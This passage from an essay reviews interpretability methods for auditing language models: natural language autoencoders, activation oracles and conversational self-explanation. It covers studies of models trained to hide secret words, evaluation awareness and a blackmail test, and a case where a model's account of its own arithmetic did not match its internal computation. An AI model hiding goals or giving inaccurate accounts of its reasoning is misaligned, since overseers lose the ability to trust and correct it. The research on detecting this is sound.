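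They also trained an NLA whose head start consisted of deliberately false guesses. It recovered 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Training was much better at removing irrelevant material than false claims. When the researchers ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the call disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of training. It took up space without helping the reconstructor, whereas a false sentence can help if it is false in a consistent way. Both NLAs also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may be a large part of what the reconstructor needs.

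These NLAs were less accurate than Anthropic's from the start, and the rate of false claims in Anthropic's stayed roughly flat during training. The fall from 21% to 7.6% may therefore not apply to larger models. But the test shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false even when the reconstruction score is good.

Šekrst and Geld explain why a false explanation can still score well. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of these words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The part about bad news is the explanation, but replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

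*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

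Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had been wrong about the feature's role, the answer would probably not have changed this way. Anthropic ran similar checks in its case studies, so the criticism applies less to those findings than to the reconstruction score. It matters most for hidden goals and beliefs, which are hardest to check independently.

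Further training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When Bazzani and Mossing used this method throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by saying less, and its descriptions became vague.

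### What would have changed the answer?

An activation comes from one run of a network, but a contrastive question also concerns an outcome that didn't happen. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could help answer such questions. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then another with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got this last question wrong, the contrastive question was whether the square had misled it or it would have been wrong anyway.

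The researchers knew the answer because they had also asked the question without the misleading square. A judge had to work it out from an NLA's description. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The researchers also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and others in which NLAs and several other tools for reading activations did not help predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. People who read only the transcript would, on this evidence, do no worse, and fluent descriptions would mislead them less often.

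Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened otherwise. If so, a loan applicant couldn't learn from an NLA what would have got her the loan, and the lender would still have to rerun the system with her file changed to find out.

Investigators can build a contrast into the verbalizer's input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had been further trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the activations it produced before that training from those it produced afterwards, and descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. This method could help an auditor find out why a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one.

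Researchers can also train a verbalizer on the results of experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran activation patching on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They then trained models to predict whether a patch would change the output, and if so, to what. The researchers can check each answer against the result of the patch, so a wrong answer counts as wrong even if it is well written. But this training is possible only for questions that an experiment can already answer.

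They also found that a model can usually explain itself better than other models can. One test scored a model's description of an activation by how well it predicted which words in other texts would produce a similar activation, with 100 as a perfect score. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50 when it described its own activations. On the same activations, Qwen3-8B scored 21, and a Llama model almost nine times larger scored at most 34.

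### Asking an oracle

An NLA determines what its descriptions mention, so an auditor with a particular question may have to read many of them before finding anything relevant. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. These included questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after an activation.

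They tested the oracles on models with secrets, including a set that gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the network. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat all the alternatives, including methods that only prompt the model.

An oracle seems closer than an NLA to what an explainer should be, because the listener can state the foil. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They compared its scores for the two answers, then repeated the question with the options reversed, in case the oracle favoured the last one.

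But a question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, it could have given a plausible guess without using the activation. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. When they trained oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

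*Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reports discouraging results. An oracle that read a model's activations just before it chose between answers A and B could barely predict the choice, scoring 0.55 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Such an oracle would give little help to an auditor who wants to know why the model chose A rather than B. The oracle also made up numbers when given activations from arithmetic problems.

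An unreliable oracle would still be useful if investigators could tell when to trust it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested ways to measure confidence in four oracles' answers, using the secret-word game. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 was useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was a much better guide to whether to trust that answer.

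They got the best results by giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words and scoring each one:

| Oracle | Correct when it answered freely | Correct when it chose from the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

When the oracles answered freely, they often wrote something generic like "secret" or "password". Giving them a list of candidate answers, which serves as a contrast class, prevents this. The scores also became informative with the list, since the higher-scoring half of the answers was right at least nine times out of ten. However, an oracle that has to choose from a list will choose something even if the truth isn't on it. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest case, in which an auditor is looking for a hidden goal and has no list of candidates, is also the most important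 for audits.

Training an oracle specially for the model under investigation can make it worse at finding what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle found the hidden word 94% of the time, an oracle trained on a model hiding a different word found it 71% of the time, and one trained on a model hiding that same word found it 35% of the time.

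A simple classifier could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, and undoing part of the oracle's training made the correct word more likely again. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was always present and never helped with the training questions. All the oracles came from one small model and the study used only five words, so the effect may not be general. Still, an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model should also use one trained on the original version, and treat any disagreement between the two as a lead.

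### When the model explains itself in conversation

Oracles answer one question at a time, without any information about who is asking. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue for a model that acts more like a teacher. They distinguish inspective interpretability, in which people study a model's internal parts, from agentic interpretability, in which the model helps a person understand it over a conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and is confused about, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. In one of their examples, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles to match.

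Pragmatic theories of explanation would recommend this. The model could also ask the user for their foil, which language models often guess wrong.

An answer can suit the listener and still be false. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

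A child who wants to learn addition would be better off with the school method, but it does not correctly explain why the model answered 95, and nothing in the conversation would reveal this. The model was not necessarily being deceptive. It had presumably learned how to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

Kim and colleagues concede that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would talk to the model while altering its internal parts, and a lying model would have to keep its story consistent with the effects of each change. As a hypothetical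 example, researchers could disable the process that finds the last digit in the addition case. If the model still described carrying the 1, they would know that its account didn't match what it was doing.

Another worry is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine. Two auditors can discuss the same circuit diagram, but if each has a different conversation with the model, they may have no common evidence. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which people can correct until it is good enough to share.

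A summary would help two auditors notice that the model had given them different accounts, but it wouldn't show which was true. If the model had described adding by the method taught in school, the summary would repeat that description. Auditors therefore also need to keep the prompts, the activations and the results of any interventions, so that a colleague can repeat the tests. Those records are the same for everyone, whereas an NLA may describe the same activation differently each time it runs.

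A regulator who receives only the summary could easily overinterpret it. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have heard that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of anything suspicious as proof of innocence. That absence proves little. In the blackmail test, the model openly voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, because the researchers had run the NLA on only 50 tokens from each long response and usually missed the relevant part. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering a whole transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A report that an NLA found nothing should therefore at least state how much of the transcript the NLA covered.
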